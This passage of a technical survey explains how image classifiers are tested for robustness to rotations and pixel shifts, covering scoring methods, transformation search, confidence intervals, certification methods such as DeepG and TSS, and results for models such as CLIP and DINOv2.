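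Most networks that chose among 360 one-degree classes depended heavily on the grid when they had trained on about 83,000 photographs or more. The results of networks that instead calculated the angle from continuous outputs changed little when Woehrer saved the pictures again. No network's performance collapsed when it had trained on only 1,474 photographs.

An object classifier gains less from using the grid, because the angle of a photograph is usually only weakly related to its class. But a classifier trained on software-rotated copies might learn to use the grid to correct for the rotation. It would then score better on a synthetic test than on photographs from a tilted camera. Testers can guard against this by saving every picture again after rotating it, as Woehrer did for his later training pictures.

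### Wrap-around and camera-like shifts

Shifting an image by a whole number of pixels needs no interpolation, but it leaves a strip at one edge that must be filled. A wrap-around (cyclic) shift fills the strip with the pixels pushed off the opposite edge. These shifts are exact and form a group. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 50,176 of them, one for each pixel.

When a camera turns slightly to the right, a strip of the scene leaves the picture on the left and a new strip enters on the right, unlike in a wrap-around shift. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, call this a realistic translation. The original picture doesn't contain the new strip, so x and g alone do not determine the shifted picture. The group therefore acts on the wider scene, of which each picture shows a part, and not on the pictures themselves.

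A tester can therefore produce a camera-like shift by cropping from a larger picture. Shifman and Weiss resize a photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cut out a square of 224 by 224. Moving this square one pixel to the right removes the leftmost column, adds a new one on the right and moves all the others one place to the left. Every pixel still comes from the photograph, so none has to be filled in or interpolated again.

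The margin limits the size of the shift. A square crop 224 pixels wide has 33 horizontal positions inside a picture 256 pixels wide, so two crops can differ by at most 32 pixels horizontally. A shift can also make the label wrong by moving the object out of the crop or bringing another one in. Shifman and Weiss used only pictures in which the labelled object stays fully visible in every crop. Shifting the crop imitates a small turn of the camera. Larger turns also change the perspective, and moving the camera sideways changes which parts of a three-dimensional scene are visible.

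The choice of shift can change the result of a test. Shifman and Weiss show that a network built to be invariant under wrap-around shifts can still change its output after a camera-like shift of one pixel. A wrap-around shift can also create a picture that no camera would take, for example by cutting a cup in two and putting its handle at the opposite edge.

### Separating a rotation from its side effects

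One control is to rotate a picture by 30 degrees and then back. The restored picture is upright, but it is blurred and has lost the same share of its corners as the tilted picture. If the empty corners are filled with black, the black triangles cover the same area in both. If a classifier recognises the restored picture but not the tilted one, these side effects alone don't explain the error. They may explain it if the classifier fails on both pictures.

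The restored picture has been interpolated twice, though, so this control can exaggerate the blur. When Gandikota and colleagues added a canonicaliser, which rotates each picture to a standard orientation, to a network already trained on rotated pictures, accuracy on the original test pictures fell from 85.5% to 79.3%. They suggest this may be because the network was not trained on doubly interpolated pictures.

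A circular mask removes differences at the border between rotated and upright pictures, but it does not remove blur. It blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, so the outline is the same at every angle. The mask has to cover the upright pictures too, or it becomes another difference between them and the rotated ones. Edixhoven and colleagues applied it in both training and testing, because the corners otherwise made rotation easy to recognise. For a classifier that has never trained on masked pictures, the fair baseline is its accuracy on masked upright pictures. The mask removes about 21% of a square picture, which matters less for centred objects than for objects near the corners.

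Testers who want to avoid blur as well can use only quarter turns, half turns and mirrorings, but this leaves out small tilts, such as 10 degrees, which may be much more common in use. They can also compare accuracy at 90, 180 and 270 degrees, where no interpolation is needed, with accuracy a degree or two to either side. A sharp drop on both sides suggests that interpolation or the border is part of the problem, since the orientation has hardly changed.

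To imitate a tilted camera, a tester needs a photograph with a wider field of view than the final image. *TSS* (2020) blackens everything outside the central circle in its tests, but notes that a physical rotation can fill the border with real parts of the scene. Rotating a large photograph and then cutting out a smaller square has the same effect. Rotating a view 224 pixels wide by 30 degrees without empty corners requires an original at least 224 × (cos 30° + sin 30°), or 306, pixels wide. A width of 317 pixels allows rotation by any angle, while the usual 256 pixels allows up to about 9 degrees. The tester should cut the upright view from the same photograph at the same size, so that both views have the same zoom.

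If no wider photograph exists, choosing suitable object classes can reduce the damage. *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024) looked for classes whose images could be rotated safely when the empty corners were filled by reflection. It rotated images by 45 degrees and calculated the mean squared difference between the filled corners and the original ones. The difference is large if the rotation cuts through an object, because the reflection then copies the object's texture into a corner. Classes with a difference above a manually set threshold were excluded, and the rest were inspected by eye.

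Testers can also rotate only the object. In *Tilt your Head*, Schmidt and Stober (2024) tested a classifier on SI-Rotation, a set of images made by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them at various angles onto other backgrounds. The frame has no empty corners, because the background doesn't turn. But the pasted edges and the mismatch between object and background can themselves cause errors. The test also differs from one that uses photographs taken with a tilted camera, because a taxi may be tilted while the mountain road under it stays level.

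## How test transformations are chosen and the results scored

A symmetry test produces several outputs for each labelled image, and the tester has to reduce them to a few numbers. The same outputs can score 100% or 25%, depending on the scoring method.

### Orbit-average accuracy, worst-case accuracy and consistency

Suppose a tester rotates four photographs by quarter turns. The classifier labels every upright photograph correctly, but it gets photograph A right in all four orientations, B in three, C in two and D in only one.

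| Photograph | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Correct versions | All correct? | Rotated copies with the same output as the upright one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | 4 of 4 | yes | 3 of 3 |
| B | right | right | wrong | right | 3 of 4 | no | 2 of 3 |
| C | right | wrong | right | wrong | 2 of 4 | no | 1 of 3 |
| D | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 of 4 | no | 0 of 3 |
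| Total | 4 of 4 | | | | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 12 |

An ordinary test uses only the 0° column and gives an accuracy of 100%. To define the other scores, let h be the classifier, x₁ to xₙ the test images and y₁ to yₙ their labels. As before, 1[…] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if not.

Orbit-average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all versions of all images:

(1/n) Σᵢ (1/|G|) Σ 1[h(gxᵢ) = yᵢ], with the inner sum over all g in G

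Here 10 of the 16 answers are right, so it is 62.5%. Worst-case accuracy counts an image only if the classifier is right on every version:

(1/n) Σᵢ min 1[h(gxᵢ) = yᵢ], with the minimum over all g in G

One wrong answer makes the minimum 0, so only photograph A counts and the score is 25%. Consistency compares each transformed copy with the original and ignores the label:

(1/n) Σᵢ (1/(|G| − 1)) Σ 1[h(gxᵢ) = h(xᵢ)], with the inner sum over all g except the do-nothing transformation

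Six of the twelve rotated copies get the same output as their original, so consistency is 50%. Including the do-nothing transformation, which always gives a match, would raise the figure to 62.5%. Pictures that look the same after a rotation similarly raise consistency. Such pictures are probably rare among photographs of moths, according to *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025), which tests classifiers on all rotated and scaled variants of each test image.

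Orbit-average accuracy predicts performance in use if every orientation is equally likely, as is roughly true for aerial photographs. For a handheld camera, weighting each version by how often it occurs gives a better prediction. Worst-case accuracy is suitable when someone can choose the orientation to cause an error, or when a single error would have serious consequences.

A consistency score means little unless accuracy is reported with it. A classifier that always outputs "cup" is 100% consistent, but with ten equally common classes it is 10% accurate.

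Accuracy alone is also incomplete, because consistency can differ even when accuracy is the same. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly when they are upright and 80 correctly after a half turn. If it fails on the same 20 photographs both times, consistency is at least 80%. If the two sets of 20 failures don't overlap, at least 40 outputs have changed, so consistency is at most 60%.

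Shifman and Weiss report consistency and a stricter score they call adversarial robustness, which is the share of images whose output stays the same under every shift they allow. Adversarial robustness can't exceed consistency, because it takes the minimum over shifts and consistency takes the average. For DINOv2, a large image model, and a shift size of 9 pixels, they found a consistency of 95.9% and an adversarial robustness of 84.2%.

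### Searching a range of transformations

A tester can try all four quarter turns of an image, but if any angle is allowed, the tester can try only some rotations and has to choose which. One random transformation per image is enough to estimate orbit-average accuracy. To estimate worst-case accuracy, the tester can draw k random transformations per image and keep the one on which the classifier does worst, a method known as worst-of-k.

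If a share p of an image's versions fail, the chance that k independent draws include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the classifier fails on 5% of the orbit, the probability that ten draws include at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Raising this to 90% takes 45 draws. If the classifier fails on only 1% of the orbit, the probability with ten draws is less than 10%.

The worst-of-k score therefore depends on k. For the four photographs in the table, the shares of failing versions are 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. With one draw per photograph, the expected score is 62.5%, which is the orbit-average accuracy. It falls to 46.9% with two draws and 26.4% with ten, and approaches the worst-case accuracy of 25% as k grows. Two published worst-case figures are comparable only if the testers searched equally thoroughly.

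A grid search tests evenly spaced settings. A grid with steps of 2 degrees will hit any unbroken run of failing angles that is at least 2 degrees wide, but it can miss a narrower one. Each new kind of transformation multiplies the number of settings to test. For example, adding five levels of zoom makes the grid five times as large.

Gradient search is meant to save effort by using the classifier's internal calculations. It starts from a random angle and shift and calculates how a small change in either would affect the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. It then changes the angle and shift slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and repeats. This requires access to the classifier's internal calculations, whereas the other methods need only its outputs.

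### Rotations and shifts on three image collections

Engstrom and colleagues compared these search methods in work dated 2017 to 2019. They rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. Their grid combined 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, making 775 settings. The gradient search took 200 steps. The table gives the accuracy of networks with ordinary training, and lower accuracy means the search found more failures.

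| Dataset | Unchanged pictures | One random setting | Worst of 10 | Gradient search | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 94% | 73% | 80% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 61% | 20% | 63% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 63% | 48% | 63% | 31% |

On MNIST, a random transformation caused an error on only about 6% of the pictures, but for 74% of the pictures, at least one setting on the grid caused an error. Reporting only the random result would have made the network look robust.

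The failures were unevenly spread across pictures. If every MNIST picture failed on the same 6% of settings, ten random draws would leave about 55% of the pictures without a failure. The actual figure was 73%, so some pictures must have had many failing settings and others very few. Engstrom and colleagues' count found that about 10% of the correctly classified pictures failed on at least a fifth of the grid, while most had only a few failing settings.

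Many failures also required a rotation and a shift together. The classifier got 71% of the MNIST digits right at every setting when only rotations were searched, and 90% when only shifts were searched, so at most 39% failed under a rotation or a shift alone. Since 74% failed somewhere on the full grid, at least 35% failed only when the two were combined, and testing each transformation separately would have missed them.

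Gradient search did surprisingly badly. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps found about as many failures as one random draw. In earlier attacks, which made tiny changes to the brightness of individual pixels, gradient searches from different starting points had reached similarly high losses. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks. Gradient search climbs to the nearest peak and stops, even if a much higher one is a few degrees away. MNIST had fewer peaks but large flat areas where the gradient gives no useful direction. The failing angles were also scattered, so a network could fail at two angles and classify the image correctly at one in between.

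Robustness to changes in pixel brightness did not protect the networks. An MNIST network trained on such changes was right at every grid setting for only 1% of digits, compared with 26% for the ordinary network. Random crops, a standard part of ImageNet training, did help. Worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was 31% with them and 17% without.

### Two defences

The obvious remedy, adding randomly rotated and shifted pictures to the training data, worked well on MNIST, partly on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on ImageNet. On ImageNet it also lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures from 76% to 66%. Engstrom and colleagues therefore tried two other methods.

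In worst-of-10 training, the program draws ten random transformations of each training picture, runs the network on all of them, and trains on the one with the highest loss. Training takes about six times as long. The other method leaves training unchanged and takes a majority vote at test time: the program applies several random rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5% to the input, and outputs the label the network gives most often. The table gives accuracy under the grid search.

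| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26% | 3% | 31% |
| Random transformations in training | 96% | 59% | 33% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97% | 69% | 53% |
| Ordinary training with a vote | 19% | 8% | 40% |
| Worst-of-10 training with a vote | 98% | 82% | 56% |

Worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet by 21 points and left accuracy on unchanged pictures at 76%. Voting gave a smaller gain, and it lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unchanged pictures from 93% to 80%. It also made the ordinary MNIST network less accurate under the grid search.

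A likely reason is that voting can take pictures outside the range that the tester chose. If the tester has rotated a picture by 30 degrees, voting can rotate it a further 15, to 45. This would also explain why the best combined results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (last row) came from networks trained on rotations of up to 40 degrees. On ImageNet the best result came from training on 30 degrees. Both defences used the same kinds of transformation that the grid tested, so these gains are not evidence of robustness to other changes.

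### Predicting the effect of a combination

A large grid is slow because the network has to run once for every setting. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, show that bilinear interpolation prevents testers from replacing the grid with separate measurements of rotation and shift that are added up, even for very small movements.

If a pixel has brightness b and its left and right neighbours have brightness a and c, then sampling the picture a distance t to the right of the pixel (or to the left, if t is negative) gives

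b + t(c − a)/2 + |t|(a − 2b + c)/2

for distances of less than one pixel. For a white pixel (1) between two black ones (0), this is 1 − |t|. Suppose a rotation moves the sampling point 0.3 pixels to the right and a shift moves it 0.3 pixels to the left. Each alone lowers the brightness from 1 to 0.7, so adding the two effects predicts 0.4. In fact the movements cancel and the brightness stays at 1.

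Bounja and Sakat derived a formula that keeps these joint effects, and used it to predict whether a combined transformation would change a network's label. They tested it on 256 photographs with 64 transformations each. The predictions were wrong 10.2% of the time, compared with 12.0% when they added the separate effects. A method that measured the change directly in several directions was slightly better, at 10.0%, but took more work to set up. The joint effects are real, but most of the prediction error has other causes. The formula may be more useful for choosing what to test. In a search on CIFAR-10, transformations selected with the formula changed 51 labels, against 41 for those selected by adding separate effects.

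### Confidence intervals

A test of 100 images under 775 settings gives 77,500 answers, but these answers are not independent of each other. If a classifier fails on a blurred photograph of a cup rotated by 10 degrees, it will probably also fail when the rotation is 12 degrees.

The tester should therefore calculate one share of correct answers per image and treat those 100 shares as the data. Suppose their mean is 62.5% and they vary as much as the four photographs in the first table, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is then about

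62.5 ± 1.96 × 28/√100, or 62.5 ± 5.5 points

Treating all 77,500 answers as independent would give an interval of ±0.3 points, which is about 16 times too narrow. Two classifiers whose scores differ by one point would then seem clearly different, even though the data aren't sufficient to tell them apart.

Testing more versions of each image narrows the interval only up to a point. In this example, the interval is ± 9.5 points with one random version per image, ± 6.0 with ten, and ± 5.5 with 775. Narrowing it further requires more photographs. If several photographs show the same cup, the tester should group them and count cups instead of photographs.

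The bootstrap is a convenient method for all three scores. The tester draws 100 images at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps every version of each image drawn. The tester calculates the score for this new set, repeats the process perhaps a thousand times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of results. To compare two classifiers, the tester calculates the difference between their scores on each new set, because some images are harder than others for both classifiers. Bounja and Sakat likewise report a paired difference, an improvement of 1.74 points with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 2.61, and they describe the 256 photographs, rather than the 16,384 decisions, as independent.

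Worst-case accuracy has one yes-or-no result per image, so the usual confidence interval for a proportion applies. For 1,000 images and a score of 25%, the 95% interval is ± 2.7 points. This interval doesn't account for failures that the search missed, which can only make the score too high.

### Measuring invariance without labels

Consistency records a change only if the classifier's top label changes. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, proposed a family of measures that also register smaller changes. They wanted to study invariance separately from accuracy, so the measures use no labels. For an output that should stay the same, the general form is

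E(f, G) = (1/(|D||G|)) Σ m(f(gx), f̄(x)), summed over all x in D and all g in G

where D is the set of test images, f̄(x) is the average output over the orbit of x, and m measures the distance between two outputs. The result is zero if the outputs never vary within an orbit, and it grows as they spread out. If the output is one confidence score and m is the squared difference, E is the average variance within an orbit. The classifier with confidences of 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 in the earlier example would score 0.06.

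Kvinge and colleagues compare a classifier's full lists of class probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose there are two classes and an orbit has two versions, and a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the first version and 0.6 on the second. The average output is 0.75 and 0.25. The two outputs' divergences from this average are about 0.072 and 0.054, so E, the mean of the two, is about 0.063. Consistency is 100% because the label is the same both times, but E is above zero because the classifier is less certain on the second version.

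They also apply the measure to the features that the network's last layers use to calculate the label, dividing the result by the average distance between the features of different images. Without this division, a network could appear more invariant just because all its features were small numbers.

Measurements confirm that a classifier can be invariant without being accurate. Kvinge and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, whose weights were still random, using rotations in steps of 45 degrees. The untrained networks were far more invariant in their class probabilities than the trained ones, including those with built-in rotation symmetry. This is probably because an untrained network gives nearly the same output for every picture, like the classifier that always outputs "cup". The untrained networks were much less invariant than the trained ones in their features,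 measured with the division just described.

In another experiment, on overhead pictures of ships and boats, networks pretrained on ImageNet learned features that were less invariant than those of networks trained from scratch, but the pretrained networks tended to be slightly more accurate.

The choice of distance can reverse a ranking. On rotated digits, the features of networks with built-in symmetry were more invariant than those of ordinary networks by Euclidean distance, but less invariant by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. Testers therefore have to report which distance their measure uses. The measures also require a known group of transformations, so they cannot handle changes such as a different background.

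Kvinge and colleagues give two kinds of error bar. Some are intervals over 100 random images, which show how much one network's score might change with other images. Others are intervals over ten networks with different starting weights, which show how much the result might change if someone trained the network again.

### Proving robustness over a range of angles

A classifier can fail between the points of a grid, however fine the grid is. Certification aims to prove that a classifier is right at every angle in a range. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which the proof succeeds. The true worst-case accuracy is at least as high as the certified accuracy and no higher than the accuracy measured under a search. In *TSS*, for example, a classifier had a certified accuracy of 30.4% on 500 ImageNet photographs under rotations of up to 30 degrees,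 and an accuracy of 37.8% under the strongest search. Its true worst-case accuracy on those photographs therefore lies between the two, apart from a small chance of error in the certificates.

Interpolation makes such proofs difficult. As the angle changes, each pixel of the rotated picture takes its brightness from a point that moves along an arc through the original. At 100 pixels from the centre, a 30-degree rotation moves this point along an arc 52 pixels long, and the interpolation formula changes every time the point enters a new grid square. The pixel's brightness can rise and fall many times during the rotation.

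DeepG, a method from 2019, deals with this by enclosing each pixel's brightness between two straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it finds the lower line:

1. It calculates the pixel's brightness at a sample of angles and fits a line that lies as close as possible to these values without rising above any of them.
2. It calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the brightness and the line can change with the angle.
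3. It lowers the line far enough to rule out a crossing between the sampled angles.

For example, suppose the gap is 0.02 in the middle of an interval 0.2 degrees wide and can change by at most 0.3 per degree. At the ends of the interval it could be as small as 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.1 = −0.01, so lowering the line by 0.01 ensures that the gap is never negative in the interval. DeepG finds the upper line in a similar way. A separate program then passes these brightness ranges through the network's layers and calculates the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each other class. If the correct class's lowest score is higher than every other class's highest score, the network is right at every angle in the range.

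The lines also enclose many pictures that no rotation would produce, so a proof can fail even when the network makes no mistake. Splitting the range into shorter intervals makes the lines fit better. On 100 MNIST digits and rotations of up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 86% with intervals of 6 degrees and 98% with intervals of 1 degree. The network classified 98% of the unrotated digits correctly, so the correctly classified digits that failed at 6 degrees did so only because the lines were too loose.

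Cohen and colleagues sped up these proofs by replacing DeepG's repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can calculate for all pixels at once. Their version, Super-DeepG, took 0.4 seconds per MNIST digit instead of 211 and certified the same share. For CIFAR-10 and rotations of up to 10 degrees, the time fell from about 40 minutes per picture to 8 seconds. Both methods certified 65% of the pictures, and the network's accuracy on unrotated pictures was 74%. Some of the speedup comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Larger pictures are still hard to certify. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of 100 pictures for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network without special training for rotations.

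Testers can also use these methods to prove that a classifier fails. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) used DeepG to show that pictures which fool a network still fool it over a range of geometric changes.

*TSS* takes a different approach, randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier runs a network on many randomly altered copies of the input and outputs the most common label. For changes such as brightness, the random alterations can be the same kind of change that the tester wants to certify, because two such changes in a row equal a single change. Interpolated rotations don't combine exactly, so for these *TSS* adds random noise to the pixels instead.

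It then tests the smoothed classifier at many angles. Let M be the largest distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the picture at the nearest tested angle, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The label is guaranteed over the whole range if it is correct at every tested angle and M is smaller than

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a position on the bell curve. TSS uses the smallest R over all tested angles. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.64. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a photograph 224 pixels wide, each value changes by less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The tested angles must therefore be very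 close together. To bound M, TSS compares the pictures at further angles in between, which takes relatively little computation because it does not involve the network. Certifying one ImageNet photograph still took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and smoothing lowers accuracy. In *TSS*, the ordinary ImageNet network classified 74.4% of unrotated photographs correctly, and the smoothed classifier 46.2%. Halving the noise raised accuracy on unrotated photographs to 55.6%, but certified accuracy was only 9.8%. Doubling the noise from its original level lowered both figures, to 32.2% and 20.0%. Under the strongest search, the ordinary network scored 37.0%, almost the same as the smoothed classifier's 37.8%. For rotations of ImageNet photographs, the main benefit of smoothing was therefore the proof, and it lowered accuracy on unrotated photographs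 by 28 percentage points.

DeepG, Super-DeepG and TSS prove their results for rotations with bilinear interpolation. A certificate for 30 degrees does not cover the same rotation with another interpolation method, or a photograph taken with a tilted camera.

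## What the tests find in current image models

Researchers have tested whether image models can name the object in a rotated photograph, estimate how far the photograph has been rotated, and tell whether it is a rotated copy of another. A model that does well on one of these tasks can do badly on another. Only the first task directly tests whether a model's label stays the same when the photograph is rotated.

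Naming what a picture shows requires an invariant output, because rotating the picture doesn't change the right answer. Identifying the rotation requires an equivariant output, because each further quarter turn adds 90 degrees to the right answer. Matching uses two pictures, and the right answer is "yes" if the second is in the orbit of the first, meaning that one of the transformations turns the first into the second.

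A low score for identifying rotations does not prove that a model misnames rotated objects. A network that computes exactly the same features for all four quarter turns of any picture can only guess the angle, but it may still name every turned cup correctly. Conversely, another model may report every angle correctly and still output "bell" for an upside-down cup.

### One-pixel shifts

Engstrom and colleagues fooled networks from 2017 to 2019 with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to a tenth of the image's width. In 2024, Shifman and Weiss tried much smaller changes on networks trained on far more data. They applied camera-like shifts of 1, 3, 5 or 9 pixels to 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set.

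Two of the networks represented the idea that enough training data makes a network robust. OpenCLIP had learned to match pictures with their captions from about two billion examples, and DINOv2 had learned from a very large collection of unlabeled pictures. A third network, AFC, represented the opposite approach, because its designers had built it to be exactly invariant under wrap-around shifts.

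Shifman and Weiss checked two outputs: the label, and the most similar picture, according to the network's features, in a set of 1,300 pictures of the same class. The table gives results for shifts of one pixel. The last two columns count a photograph only if no allowed shift changed the output.

| Network | Accuracy | Label unchanged by a random shift | Label unchanged by every shift | Most similar picture unchanged by every shift |
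|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 65.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 89.8% |

The best-known result of this work is that a one-pixel shift can change which picture OpenCLIP and DINOv2 return as most similar for about 40% of photographs. Labels changed much less often. For DINOv2, a one-pixel shift can change the label of 6.5% of photographs, and a random one-pixel shift changed only 2.4% of labels.

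Requiring the most similar picture to stay the same is a strict test. Among 1,300 photographs of golf balls, several may be almost equally close to the one in the test, and a tiny change in the features could then reorder them. Shifman and Weiss use this test because other programs often build on a network's features, and a stable label on one task doesn't guarantee stable features for another. They also show that DINOv2's probability for "golf ball" changed drastically over 32 crops of one photograph that differed only by small sideways shifts.

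AFC did best on every measure of stability, but its guarantee did not extend to camera-like shifts. A one-pixel shift still fooled it on 11% of photographs according to Shifman and Weiss's summary, or 10% according to their table. These figures again refer to the most similar picture, while AFC's label changed for under 3% of the photographs.

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 did not stand out, despite their very large training collections. DINOv2's labels were about as stable as those of ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network. The two differed by 0.9 points, which means little with only 1,000 photographs. OpenCLIP's accuracy is harder to compare because its classifier looks up similar pictures, while most of the others used a trained linear classifier. Shifman and Weiss made all these outputs more stable without retraining by choosing the crop with a fixed rule. The networks date from 2023 or earlier,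 so newer ones may behave differently.

### Naming rotated objects

Large rotations disrupt classification far more than one-pixel shifts do. Singhal and colleagues rotated ImageNet photographs by random multiples of 45 degrees, then classified the object in each using ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT) with ordinary training, and CLIP, which compares the picture with the name of each class. For the last column, the program used the known angle to turn each picture back before classifying it.

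| Network | Upright | Rotated at random | Rotated, then turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 49.0% | 70.8% |
| ViT | 79.4% | 58.8% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 67.0% | 75.3% |

The last column shows that side effects such as missing corners account for only about 2 points of the loss. Orientation itself accounts for about 22 points for ResNet-50, 19 for the vision transformer and 8 for CLIP.

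These averages slightly overstate the networks' accuracy on rotated images, because one in eight random rotations is by 0 degrees. CLIP's accuracy on the other seven orientations must be about (67.0 − 77.1/8) ÷ (7/8), or 66%. The same calculation gives 56% for the vision transformer and 46% for ResNet-50.

CLIP was clearly the most robust of the three. It differs from the others in both its training pictures and its training method, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. CLIP was much less robust on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy on rotated pictures was 65%, but rose to 94% when a canonicaliser first turned each picture to its most typical orientation. On STL-10, which has similar classes but larger pictures, the same step raised accuracy only from 93% to 98%. Blur can't explain the low CIFAR-10 score, because turning a picture back doesn't remove blur. Perhaps a picture 32 pixels wide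 has too few other cues for CLIP to recognise it sideways.

Rotation also affects models whose output should turn with the picture. Singhal and colleagues tested SAM, a model that marks the pixels belonging to an object, on photographs after random quarter turns. It scored 62.1 on a standard measure of mask quality, compared with 66.3 when a program undid the turns first. Quarter turns need no interpolation, so the 4.2-point loss must come from the orientation.

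The available figures for DINO-type networks come from ObjectNet, a broader test that shows objects in unusual poses and unusual places. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 79.0%, which is 13 points above DINOv2 and level with the caption-trained SigLIP 2 at 78.6%. The gain could come from better handling of backgrounds, and it doesn't show how DINOv3 would label an ordinary photograph rotated by 90 degrees.

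The evidence for multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, is also more indirect. The thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) compares Gemma-3's descriptions of a photograph at different rotations. It grades whether the subject's identity, demographic details and the scene stay the same, and it reports failures that further training on rotated copies corrected. These grades don't convert into an accuracy, because a free description can change in small ways even if the model still recognises the main object.

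*Seeing Across Views* (2025) tests models on spatial questions about scenes with robots. Its experimenters turned the views from fixed cameras upside down and left those from cameras on the robot's gripper unchanged. The stronger models lost accuracy. The weaker ones had little accuracy to lose because they already did badly on the upright views, which is a reason to read any small drop together with the starting score. According to the paper, engineers control how they mount a robot's cameras, so upside-down views should be rare in that setting.

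Image transformations are less likely to preserve spatial answers than object names. The paper calls the change a vertical flip. If that means mirroring the image rather than rotating it 180 degrees, it also swaps a robot's left and right arms, and some of the original answers may no longer be correct.

### Identifying how a picture was rotated

RotBench contains 350 photographs, 300 in the main set and 50 in a smaller one. Niu and colleagues rotated each by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees anticlockwise and asked multimodal models to choose the angle from four lettered options in random order. The human average of above 97% comes from the smaller set. The table gives the accuracy of three models on the main set in 2025, without extra help.

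| Model | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99% | 51% | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini Flash | 100% | 30% | 72% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 69% | 93% | 19% |

(The paper's table gives the Gemini model as version 2.5 and its text as version 2.0.)

Nearly perfect scores on upright pictures are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that always answered "0 degrees" would also score 100%. Qwen comes close to this, answering mostly "0 degrees" and sometimes "90 degrees". Evidently, GPT-4o can recognise upside-down pictures but cannot tell which way a sideways picture is turned.

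To limit the cost, Niu and colleagues tested the stronger models of the time, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only on the smaller set of 50 photographs. These models also recognised upright pictures. The best on upside-down pictures, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got more than 70% right. None could reliably tell a 90-degree rotation from a 270-degree one. With 50 photographs, a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 percentage points either way, so the test can show a large gap between models and people but can't reliably rank models with similar scores.

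The group of rotations and reflections may explain the confusion between 90 and 270 degrees. Turning a photograph by 90 degrees and then mirroring it left to right gives the same picture as mirroring it first and then turning it by 270 degrees. So mirroring a picture that lies on one side makes it lie on the other, while upright and upside-down pictures keep their orientation.

If a model's features do not change under mirroring, a cup turned by 90 degrees has the same features as the mirrored cup turned by 270 degrees, so the model must give both the same angle. If a photograph and its mirror image are equally likely, the model's average accuracy at 90 and 270 degrees can't exceed 50%, by the same argument that limits an invariant classifier on 6s and 9s. GPT-4o averages 44% at those two angles, Gemini Flash 37% and Qwen 30%.

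Training often makes features less sensitive to mirroring. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* that DINOv2, DINOv3 and an ordinary vision transformer all learned from both original and mirrored pictures. However, CLIP-type training usually uses only random crops, and multimodal models often use encoders trained this way, so mirrored training pictures are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

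The same pattern appeared when Niu and colleagues tried to help the models. Asking Gemini Flash to reason in steps raised its accuracy at 90 degrees from 30% to 63% but lowered it at 270 degrees from 44% to 19%. Training a model further on other pictures greatly improved its accuracy at 180 degrees, but every gain at 90 or 270 degrees came with a loss at the other angle. Captions, depth maps and outlines of the objects made no consistent difference.

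Voting over rotated copies did help the weaker models. The program rotates the picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, has the model estimate each copy's orientation, subtracts the added rotation from each answer and takes the most common result. For example, a picture at 90 degrees becomes upright when rotated by another 270. If the model correctly answers "0 degrees" for that copy, subtracting 270 gives −270, which is the same as 90. The method needs four answers per picture and a list of the possible orientations in advance.

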